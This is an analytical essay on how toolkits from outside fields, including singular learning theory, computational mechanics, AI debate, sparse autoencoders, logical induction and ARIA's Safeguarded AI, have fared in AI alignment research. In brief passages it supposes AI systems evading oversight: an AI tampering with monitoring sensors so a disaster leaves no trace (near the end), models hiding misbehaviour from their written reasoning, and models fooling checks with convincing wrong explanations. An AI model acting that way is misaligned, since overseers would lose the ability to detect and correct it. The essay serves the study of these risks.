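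Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, doubts the significance of singular learning theory, especially for explaining why networks generalise, meaning that they do well on new data. The theory's main results describe what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity, whereas the puzzle is why networks do well with limited data. A preference for simple solutions also helps only if the simple solutions are the right ones. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, agreed that the theory doesn't yet offer everything people want from it, but thought that Skalse's preferred explanation also concerns singular models and so could be part of the same theory.

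*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises the related objection that the theory's approximations can be very far off for large networks with finite data. The approximations also require the singularity to be exact. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w² behaves like w⁴ until ε falls to about 0.00000001, and like w² below that. The theory's coefficient is therefore 1/2, even if nobody ever has enough data to observe anything but 1/4.

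Defenders can answer that estimates only need to work at the scale researchers care about. That makes the theory's value an empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed. Its users are still mostly the researchers developing it, but Resolution is investing heavily in it. In October 2026, Resolution reported that its AI agents had produced a computer-checked proof of resolution of singularities, which it was already using to extend the theory.

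### Computational mechanics

Physicists developed computational mechanics to work out what an observer must remember about a process's past to predict its future. Paul Riechers, a physicist trained in the subject, and Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, applied it to language models and founded the research organisation Simplex. The theory fits these models closely because they learn by predicting the next piece of text.

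The main concept is the belief state, which is the set of probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden condition of whatever is producing the data. Suppose a machine has two hidden modes, A and B. It prints a 1 with probability 0.9 in mode A and 0.3 in mode B, and otherwise prints a 0. After each symbol, it switches modes with probability 0.2. An observer who starts with no idea of the mode and sees a 1 should raise the probability of A from 0.5 to:

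(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Allowing for a possible switch, the probability that the machine is in mode A is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. If the first symbol had been a 0, the same calculation would give 0.275. Every possible history gives a probability between 0 and 1, so the belief states are points on a line. With three hidden modes, they are points in a triangle. For some processes the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

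This gives an unusually specific prediction. If a network learns to predict such a process well, its internal activity might contain the same fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports an experiment that tested this. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next symbol and gave it no information about the hidden modes. They recorded its residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, at every position in every input. They then looked for a linear map, a set of fixed weighted sums, that would turn this activity into the true belief states.

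The geometry found in the network closely resembled the fractal that the theory predicted. A better match also went with lower loss, which suggests that the network was using the geometry to predict. Such a detailed match is hard to explain as an accident, particularly because the shape came from the theory and not from looking at the network.

The translation works so well here because the researchers chose the process that produced the data, so they could calculate the right belief states and compare them with the network's activity. The same comparison isn't possible for a chatbot, because nobody can write down the hidden modes behind the text of the internet. The theory may still help researchers decide what kind of structure to look for, but it has not yet produced a tool that an alignment team would adopt, such as one for finding a hidden goal in a large model.

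### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 using ideas from complexity theory. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover to decide whether to believe its claim. In the alignment version, the verifier is a human judge and the prover is an AI system. For some problems, the judge can check the answer directly. For example, finding values that satisfy thousands of constraints may take an enormous amount of computation, but a person given the values can check the constraints one by one. Debate extends this kind of checking to harder problems by adding a second AI system that attacks the first one's claims.

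Suppose Alice claims a false total for a ledger of 1,024 entries, and the judge has no time to add them up. Bob asks Alice for the totals of the two halves. If these add up to her claimed total, at least one of them must be false, and Bob picks it out. Alice then has to split that half, and so on. After ten rounds only one entry is left, and the judge can look it up and see that Alice is wrong. If her original total were correct, she could pass the same questioning by answering honestly.

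Irving and colleagues proved a much more general result. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial-time computations, roughly those that computer scientists consider feasible, can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe this class is far larger than what the judge could solve alone.

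Barnes's human debates showed that the translation didn't account for debaters who can't locate a flaw. In the ledger example, Bob must know which half is wrong. If he can only tell that the total looks wrong, Alice may win. Later theory has tried to fix this. A 2024 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras let the debaters work efficiently, without unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) then dealt with flaws that neither side can find. Alice breaks her argument into subclaims, and Bob only has to estimate how probable each one is. To challenge an estimate, Alice must say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

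Suppose Alice's argument has 100 independent steps and one is probably false, but nobody knows which. Bob can give each step a probability of 99%. The chance that they are all true is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion. Alice can't easily show that any particular estimate is wrong because she doesn't know where the flaw is.

If Bob had said 99.9% for each step, the result would have been 90%. Because such a small difference in the estimates can turn doubt into high confidence, the protocol gives useful answers only for arguments that are more stable than this one. Without that stability, an honest Bob can still defeat a false argument, but a true one may fail too, which is safer than letting false arguments succeed.

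Theorists were still improving debate protocols in late 2026. The prover-estimator protocol's guarantees hold only on average. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) introduces a protocol that handles the same stable problems and is simpler to run and analyse. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions the original match between complexity theory and alignment. An advanced AI system's main advantage over people may come more from having learned facts about the world that they haven't than from being able to do longer calculations. If so, models of debate based on complexity theory focus on the wrong advantage. A judge can check a long calculation in pieces, but it is less clear how to break up a chemist's well-founded hunch.

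Experiments have lagged behind the theory. In the first experiment, in 2018, the judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels to argue for different answers. In later work with language models, weak models judged debates between stronger ones. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a 2024 study of this kind as showing that such oversight works in some conditions but breaks down when the gap in ability is too large. This is worrying because debate is meant for cases where the gap is large.

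*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer could use debate to argue that a system is safe. The developer would have to defend four main claims, and the argument assumes a low-stakes setting, where no single mistake is disastrous. The sketch is therefore at best a plan for adopting debate. Debate has produced more theorems than any other borrowed toolkit covered here, but it has had little visible effect on how companies train their models.

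### Sparse dictionary learning

By contrast, researchers adopted sparse dictionary learning very quickly, and the doubts came later. They hoped it would untangle superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is then a pattern across many neurons, and dictionary learning tries to find those patterns.

Three features can share two neurons, for instance, if they point in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) and only one is active at a time. When the second feature is active at strength 2, the two neurons have activations of −1 and 1.74. Neither number means much on its own, but a dictionary containing the three directions lets us describe the pair as two units of the second feature.

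A sparse autoencoder learns such a dictionary. It is a small network that takes a list of activity values x and calculates:

f = max(0, Wx + b)  
x̂ = Df

The list f contains the strength of each dictionary element, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from them. Training adjusts W, b and D to make this sum small:

|x − x̂|² + α · (sum of the strengths in f)

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second term penalizes using many elements at once, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each element and try to work out what it represents. By 2024, Anthropic had scaled the method up from a one-layer network to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models.

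In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used sparse autoencoders to try to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were absent from the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple weighted sums of a model's activity fitted to labelled examples. Partly because of this result, and partly because other attempts had also disappointed, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described a project in which the ambitious methods didn't help, but subtracting the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on another did.

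A probe needs labelled examples of what it should find, so it can't replace a method meant to discover features nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders are meant to do this, but they may not do it well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features and found that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Nobody knows the true features of real models, so a failure like this would be hard to notice there.

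Sparse autoencoders are still in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool in June. A month earlier, however, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) noted that their output is hard to interpret and introduced a method that instead turns a model's activity into ordinary text.

More recent work questions the problem the import was supposed to solve. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, whereas earlier researchers had mostly looked at what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts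 at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

The 1% figure describes single occasions, so a neuron could still add unrelated concepts at different times. Facts also turned out to involve many neurons, although these were generally related to the fact. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for safety tasks. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples. Probes therefore remain hard to beat, both for methods borrowed from neuroscience and for methods that use the network's own neurons.

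In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was moving away from its long-term aim of breaking a model down into parts that people can understand. Sparse dictionary learning was central to that aim. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning.

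### Two advances from inside machine learning

The modern form of RLHF dates from a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others. In one of its best-known demonstrations, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons between short clips, without anyone having to write a formula for a good backflip. The paper built mainly on earlier work in reinforcement learning, some of which had already trained systems on human ratings or preferences. Its new contribution was making this kind of training efficient enough for deep neural networks.

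"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) had co-authors with varied backgrounds. Leike came from reinforcement learning theory, Christiano had trained in theoretical computer science, and Amodei had trained in physics. By 2017 they were all working on machine learning, so counting outsiders by their degrees would give a different answer from counting them by their recent papers.

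The method also contains an old import. To learn from comparisons, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and researchers use one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, the rule gives a 73% chance that people prefer the first. By 2017 this was a standard way to rank things from comparisons, and researchers could use it without bringing a statistician into the field. It seems fairest to call RLHF home-grown even though it uses this older rule.

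The second example is the very recent discovery that individual neurons in language models are far easier to understand than most researchers had thought, though people still dispute how much this means. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated from preliminary checks of one language model, Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. In 2023, raters of a small model could form no hypothesis about the typical neuron. Cammarata attributes the change partly to better tools and partly to changes in how engineers design networks.

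Cammarata is very much an insider. Cammarata and Chris Olah found the image-model circuit that helped convince the field of superposition, and Cammarata now argues that they misread it. The circuit seemed to store information about cars in neurons for dogs, but no later part of the network reads that information back out.

Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire then tested the idea on a larger model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts they studied, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, although using random text makes the task easier.

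Nearly all the work that Tigges and colleagues cite for studying neurons comes from machine learning. One exception is a 1985 paper by the psychologists Murphy and Medin on what makes a concept coherent. Rather than a toolkit, it provides an idea, which bears on whether a neuron's responses count as one thing or several.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, it rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if each of those neurons has a clear job, nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to find out why a model chose one word. So neurons may be good units for interpretability without making large models easy to understand.

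### Would insiders have got there anyway?

Insiders would almost certainly have found sparse dictionary learning themselves, because they did. Arora and colleagues had used it to study word meanings by 2018, and Yun and colleagues applied it to transformers in 2021. Yun's team included Bruno Olshausen, one of the neuroscientists who introduced the method in the 1990s, and Yann LeCun, a leading figure in machine learning. In 2023, two separate groups published the work that made it popular. Because several teams arrived at the method within a few years, losing any one of them would probably have delayed it only slightly.

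Importing this toolkit may even have slowed the field somewhat, since researchers could have kept studying neurons throughout, as some did. But the detour was reasonable, because studying neurons looked hopeless with the tools available in 2023.

Machine-learning researchers could probably have done much of the computational mechanics experiment themselves. They have worked with hidden-mode models for decades, routinely fit linear maps to network activity, and might well have checked whether a transformer tracks the hidden mode. But without computational mechanics, they would have had little reason to expect a fractal, and a vague match would have been less convincing than a detailed one.

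Singular learning theory is harder to judge because its applications have closer precedents in machine learning than the theory does. Machine-learning researchers had no substitute for Watanabe's general results, which depend on a deep theorem in algebraic geometry. But Ji and colleagues point out that, when the loss is a simple bowl, the estimated coefficient is half the effective number of parameters, a measure David MacKay published in 1992. Susceptibilities are also closely related to influence functions, an established method for estimating how a training example affects a model. A machine-learning researcher using influence functions might have achieved a similar correction to the reward model. To show that the algebraic geometry was necessary, its supporters would need a practical result that depends on cases like w⁴, and there was very little sign of such cases in the bracket experiment.

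Debate needed complexity theory, since its main results are theorems in that field. Christiano already knew complexity theory and was already working on alignment, so no outsider had to connect the two, and both subjects have close ties to computer science. Outsiders came later. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites a paper from earlier that year, co-written by Mario Szegedy, on how little of a judge's time a debate needs. Szegedy helped prove the PCP theorem. By then, alignment researchers had spent eight years turning a vague worry about supervising AI into a problem that a complexity theorist could work on.

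## Where have imports stalled, and why?

Attempts to import toolkits into alignment have stalled at each of the four steps. The toolkit may not match the problem, the translation may drop something important, there may be no way to test it on a real system, or nobody may use the result even if it is sound. Two of the most ambitious attempts, one using logic and decision theory and the other using category theory and formal verification, ran into different combinations of these problems.

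### How each step fails

Imported tools are easily matched to the wrong problem because researchers mean different things by alignment. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment varied widely, were often shallow and were sometimes missing. Some papers treat it as coordinating the objectives of people and machines, while one treats it as a matter of preferences between social norms. A game theorist could solve the coordination problem without helping someone who is worried about norms. Programmes such as Refine, which invited newcomers to develop their own approaches to alignment, face the same risk.

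A translation can go wrong even when the match is good. The Bradley–Terry rule used in RLHF gives each answer a single score. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the best fit scores all three equally and predicts an even split for every pair, which hides the raters' systematic disagreement. RLHF works well despite this, so a translation can lose information and still be useful.

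A theory can't be tested when nobody can observe what it describes, which is the obstacle to applying computational mechanics to chatbots. Adoption can fail later for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, since developers may find a method too slow or too expensive, or may already have a simpler one. Sparse autoencoders, for example, had mixed results on practical tasks, which gave developers little reason to rely on them.

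Funders need to know which step failed before they decide what to do next, because a false match is a reason to stop, but an untested theory may still be right.

### Logic and decision theory at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, concentrated on mathematical research from about 2013. It ran workshops for mathematicians and hired several of them. Among the hires were Scott Garrabrant, who had worked on combinatorics, and Andrew Critch, who had applied algebraic geometry to statistical models. MIRI wanted their mathematical ability more than their particular specialties, and had them work mostly on logic, probability and decision theory.

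Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out the aims in a 2014 research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They noted that in 1950 Claude Shannon described a procedure that would play perfect chess given unlimited computing power, 47 years before a computer beat the world champion. They argued that nobody could write down an equivalent procedure for a highly intelligent agent acting in the real world, even assuming unlimited computing power. They wanted to know how such an agent should reason about a world that contains it, how it should choose when others can predict its choice, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

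One of the problems was logical uncertainty. In ordinary probability theory, anything that follows from what a reasoner already accepts has a probability of 1. The digits of π follow from its definition, so an ideal reasoner should be certain of all of them. A real reasoner who hasn't calculated a distant digit has to divide the probability among its possible values, and the standard theory doesn't explain how.

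Garrabrant, Critch, Soares and two colleagues proposed a solution in *Logical Induction* (2016), MIRI's main result. They treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means 30% confidence that the statement is true. The prices change each day as the reasoner keeps thinking. A reasoner satisfies their criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

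Suppose the reasoner prices shares in every statement of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader can sell one share for each of 1,000 digits and collect $500. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader pays out about $100 and keeps about $400. The trader can repeat this without end, staking a limited amount each time, so the reasoner fails the criterion. To satisfy it, the reasoner's prices for distant digits must approach 10 cents, unless an efficient strategy can find a pattern in the digits.

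Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm satisfies the criterion, and that the criterion implies many other good properties. For instance, the reasoner learns accurate beliefs about its own beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. The foundation Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016, with considerable reservations. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, partly because a leading machine-learning researcher outside MIRI had reviewed the paper very favourably.

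But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and most of the guarantees hold only eventually, with no limit on how long that takes. The result is also hard to test on a language model. If a model gives a 10% chance that a distant digit of π is a 7, its answer fits the theory, but common sense gives the same answer, since there are ten digits and no obvious pattern. The most capable AI systems turned out to be neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. Nobody writes the rules they reason by, so there was no obvious place to put a better theory of reasoning.

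### How MIRI judged its own work

MIRI's own assessments became steadily more pessimistic, but they concern different lines of work. In 2017 it began new, mostly private research that involved more engineering, and in December 2020 its leaders reported that this effort had largely failed. They were not referring to the earlier work on logic and decision theory, which continued on a smaller scale.

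In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The team working on the foundations of agency left that year to continue independently. According to MIRI's newsletter, Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results soon enough.

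So MIRI gave up on its schedule but still thought the problems were worth solving. Yudkowsky had defended work on them in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world where people want to reach the Moon but don't know Newton's laws. Its mathematicians study a cannonball fired so fast that it circles the Earth forever. People who can't explain the cannonball's path have little chance of aiming a rocket, even if nobody plans to build such a cannon. Supporters add that very few people have looked for such a theory of intelligence, and that motion also looked hopelessly messy before Newton. Sceptics reply that intelligence may really be messy, in which case a simple theory would leave out most of what matters.

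Difficulty doesn't fully explain what happened, although MIRI's effort was small and it is reasonable to argue that the problems were the right ones but hard. Logical uncertainty was one of the problems MIRI named in advance, and Garrabrant and colleagues made impressive progress on it, yet this brought nobody noticeably closer to aligning a real system. A defender can answer that the theory needs several parts and that one is no use alone, as a theory of gravity would be without a theory of motion. That may be true, but anyone could excuse a stalled programme this way unless its supporters also say which partial results should be useful on their own.

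The programme was partly adopted, since other theorists have built on it. For example, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, extends the ideas behind logical induction to decision-making. The import made the most progress on work that researchers could judge by proof alone, and stalled when it had to be applied to real AI systems.

### Safeguarded AI: the original plan

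The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds high-risk research, took a more practical approach. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the plan as the programme's first director. He objected that developers decide whether a model is safe by trying a finite set of questions. If they find a problem, they know there is one, but if they don't, they learn little about the questions they never asked. He wanted a guarantee that covers every plausible situation:

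for every starting condition C in a set I, P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p

To prove that an AI system meets a safety requirement, people and AI systems would first build a mathematical model of the part of the world where the system will act. They would then write the requirement precisely. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the chance that the system harms someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. An AI system would then search for a proof that the requirement holds, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

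A water heater shows how a proof can cover cases that tests can't. Suppose a neural network chooses a heating level u between 0 and 60 each minute, and the temperature x then changes as follows:

next x = 0.8x + 0.2u

If x is at most 60, the next temperature is at most 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 60 = 60. So water that starts at or below 60 degrees never exceeds 60, however long the heater runs and whatever the network does within its limits. No number of test runs could establish this. But if the Sun also warms the tank and the model leaves that out, the water can overheat even though the proof is valid. The guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the world, so Dalrymple's plan had people audit the models and had software check incoming data for signs that a model was wrong.

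The plan combined two imports. Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software and hardware, is an established part of computer science. Category theory is more distant, a very abstract branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine. ARIA wanted to use it to join models written in different mathematical languages. In one of Dalrymple's examples, a lockdown in an epidemic model changes the demand for electricity in a model of the power grid.

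Dalrymple hoped to refute the claims that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that AI systems trained to meet such a specification could not compete, and that nobody would use them even if they could. His larger hope was for an international consensus that developers should use the most advanced AI only inside systems with formal safety guarantees.

### What ARIA has spent and changed

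ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. According to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), its whole Mathematics for Safe AI area, which then included the programme, spent £2.3 million on research in the year to March 2025 and £14.6 million the year after. The programme therefore spent at most about £17 million on research over those two years, less than a third of its budget.

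ARIA made a large bet on mathematics. Its *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, of which six have some form of the word "category" in their titles and several others use terms from category theory. The updated list shows that at least seven had closed by September 2026 and at least 11 were still active, though a closed project may simply have reached the end of its grant.

ARIA made the first big change in late 2025, when it cancelled a plan to give £18 million to a single organisation for machine-learning research. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would soon appear in ordinary models. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen none of the applicants.

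Early in 2026, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and turned to cybersecurity. The June 2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had assumed developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, and that this had proved wrong. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director.

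Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, moves the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. It also says that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will instead try to make society more resilient by using AI to produce software that attackers can't easily break. ARIA now accepts proposals on a rolling basis from teams that would build such software in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks it. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

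### Has Safeguarded AI failed?

The record doesn't support calling the programme a failure. It has about a year left, most of its money was unspent in March 2026, and ARIA dropped the machine-learning work because general models were improving quickly, not because the mathematics had failed. Formal verification has also worked well in cybersecurity. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including attacks on a helicopter that can carry a crew.

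However, the programme has moved away from the alignment problem. It began as a way to keep powerful AI within safe limits and is now mainly a way to check what AI produces. Secure software could reduce the harm a misaligned system can do, but it doesn't change the system's goals. Ammann also notes that how much AI can help the programme depends on how aligned and reliable the models are. To that extent, the programme relies on the success of other people's alignment research.

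The original plan has stalled mostly at adoption, because agreement on gatekeepers looks less likely. After feedback on the first version of the plan, ARIA brought forward its work with potential users so that their needs could shape the tools. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. This work can prevent a bad translation, but it can't make rival companies and governments agree to limits.

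The value of category theory is still unknown. Ammann calls it a bet, and compares its ambition to that of the relational model, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which became the basis of most modern databases. If the cybersecurity projects succeed with existing proof tools, they will be evidence for formal verification but not for category theory. A better test would be whether the new tools let engineers verify a system made of very different parts, such as software, a neural network and a power grid, that they could not verify with existing tools.

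### Do good ideas come from distant analogies?

Matching a toolkit to a problem usually starts with an analogy, and studies of scientists and designers suggest that useful analogies mostly come from the same field or a closely related one. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year recording meetings in four leading US molecular biology laboratories, because scientists' later accounts of a discovery often leave out the reasoning that led to it.

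Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, and only two compared biology with something outside biology. The rest compared the problem with work on the same organism or another one. Scientists used distant analogies mainly to explain an idea to someone else, not to solve a problem.

Some variety still helped. Dunbar described two laboratories that met a similar technical problem. In one, people had worked on a range of organisms and methods, and they used that experience to find a solution. In the other, nearly everyone knew the same bacterium, and solving the problem by trial and error took much longer. For alignment, the equivalent of the first laboratory might be a team that mixes several parts of machine learning and statistics, rather than one that adds an algebraic geometer.

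Four laboratories are a small sample, and none of them revolutionized biology during the year. Distant analogies could be rare and still matter greatly when they occur. They are also more likely to come up in a field without agreed methods than in molecular biology, where a close comparison is nearly always available.

In *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources of inspiration?* (2015), Joel Chan, Steven Dow and Christian Schunn studied a larger set of ideas, about 700 from 12 challenges on OpenIDEO. People use this website to propose solutions to social problems and list the examples that inspired them. The researchers measured how distant each source was from the challenge by using a computer model to compare their topics. They counted an idea as creative if the experts running the challenge shortlisted it.

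Ideas that cited sources did better than ideas that didn't, but those with closer sources reached the shortlist more often than those with distant ones. The pattern held across challenges. This counts against the middle version of the claim, at least for inspiration. But the experts may have preferred ideas that looked practical, and people who build on close sources may understand the problem better. Reaching the shortlist in a design contest is also very different from making a scientific breakthrough.

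A companion study of the same website by Chan and Schunn suggests that distance may help later in the process. Combining unlike ideas had little immediate benefit but was more likely to help after people had developed the results through further rounds. That would fit the history of imports into alignment, where spotting a resemblance took far less work than translating the idea afterward. Neither Dunbar nor Chan and colleagues studied a trained specialist applying a whole toolkit, so their results are better evidence about where to look for a match than about whether a specialist can make one work.

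### The bitter lesson

Imports can also stall because a simpler method overtakes them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that this has happened repeatedly in AI. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system, which satisfies them and helps at first. Progress then slows, and a general method that makes better use of growing computing power eventually outperforms the system.

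In chess, programs based on extensive search beat those based on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then relied even less on such knowledge. Sutton concluded that researchers should give systems methods for discovering complexity instead of building in what researchers have already discovered.

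The cancelled part of Safeguarded AI fits this pattern. ARIA had planned to pay for specialised training in formal modelling and proof, but general models began to acquire those skills without it. Dalrymple's plan took Sutton's argument into account elsewhere. It quotes the essay and therefore aims for a general language in which people and AI systems can write many different models, rather than a fixed list of the kinds of things in the world. More capable general models are also unlikely to make a proof checker obsolete, because they can use it to prove more.

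Some evidence suggests that the lesson also applies to tools for understanding models, though this is less clear. A person can study only a few neurons in detail, while AI agents can now describe huge numbers of them, and the descriptions should improve as the agents do. A method that needs an expert to examine every circuit by hand will fall behind as models grow.

But Sutton's examples all have a clear measure of success. A chess program wins or loses, so developers can use more computing power to make it win more often. Nobody has an equally good measure of whether an explanation of a neural network is true. If developers train a system to produce explanations that people find convincing, more computing power may make its wrong explanations more convincing. Outside expertise could be most useful for working out what a correct explanation would have to predict. General methods could then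 search for explanations that make those predictions.

The bitter lesson also can't explain every disappointment in interpretability. Sparse autoencoders learn their dictionaries from data and can use a lot of computing power, so by Sutton's argument they should have done better than reading circuits by hand. Their difficulties seem to come more from a poor match between dictionary elements and what networks do.

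Researchers can assess a proposed import partly by asking whether a much more capable general model would make it redundant or more useful. A hand-built theory of how chatbots represent grammar would probably become redundant, while a way to check a model's claims would become more useful, provided that the model can't fool it.

### When is an import only a new vocabulary?

The clearest warning sign is that a proposal offers no predictions beyond those of existing methods. Suppose someone borrows "phase transition" from physics to describe a sudden change during training. If the term means only that the error fell quickly, a graph of the error would already show that.

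Singular learning theory can do more than this. In Bayesian learning, it predicts that with n training examples the favoured solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of:

nL + λ ln n

where L is the solution's average loss and λ is its learning coefficient. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 20, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 30. With 1,000 examples, the simple one scores about 648 and the complex one about 707, so learning favours the simple one. The scores become equal when 0.01n = 10 ln n, at about 9,100 examples, and beyond that the complex one wins. An experiment could find that the switch happens at 2,000 examples or never happens, and either result would count against the theory or the way researchers had applied it.

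Another sign is that ordinary terms could replace all the borrowed ones with no loss of meaning, as when "the model's immune system" means only a set of filters. A project has borrowed a field's language but not its toolkit if a specialist from that field would do nothing in the project that a careful reader of a popular book on the subject could not.

A proposal is also suspicious if its proponents can't say when the borrowed method would fail. Real toolkits depend on assumptions. Much of the economic theory of contracts, for example, assumes that an agent responds predictably to rewards. Someone who applies it to a language model should be able to say what serves as the reward, and what they would expect to see if the model didn't respond to it. An experimenter can't test a proposal that explains good and bad behaviour equally well after the fact.

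A new vocabulary can still be worth having if it makes work easier. Arabic numerals express the same numbers as Roman ones, but they make multiplication much simpler. Supporters of category theory could make a similar case for their diagrams, even if the diagrams lead to no new predictions. They would need to show that engineers can combine and check models faster, or with fewer mistakes, using the diagrams than using their current notation.

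## Whom should an alignment team hire?

An alignment team that wants an outside toolkit may not need to hire an outsider. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the best-known argument for hiring one, recommends recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, but its case depends much more on broad mathematical ability than on rare toolkits. When MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, the main shortage they described was of senior people who can supervise others.

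### The case for physicists

Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He thinks they work on easy problems instead of the ones that could decide whether humanity survives. In his post, he takes this as given and tries to explain why it happens.

Selection explains part of this. Suppose Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check the answer. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, produces some small results, and keeps going because he and his funders can see progress. If this happens across a field, most of the people who stay will be working on tractable problems, whether or not those problems matter.

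Wentworth also thinks newcomers turn away from hard problems of their own accord. Carol, who is studying the same problem as Alice, realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so a disaster might leave no trace in the data. She can't see how to begin, so within seconds she goes back to something easier. She justifies the switch afterwards, for example by saying that the easier work will at least help with today's models.

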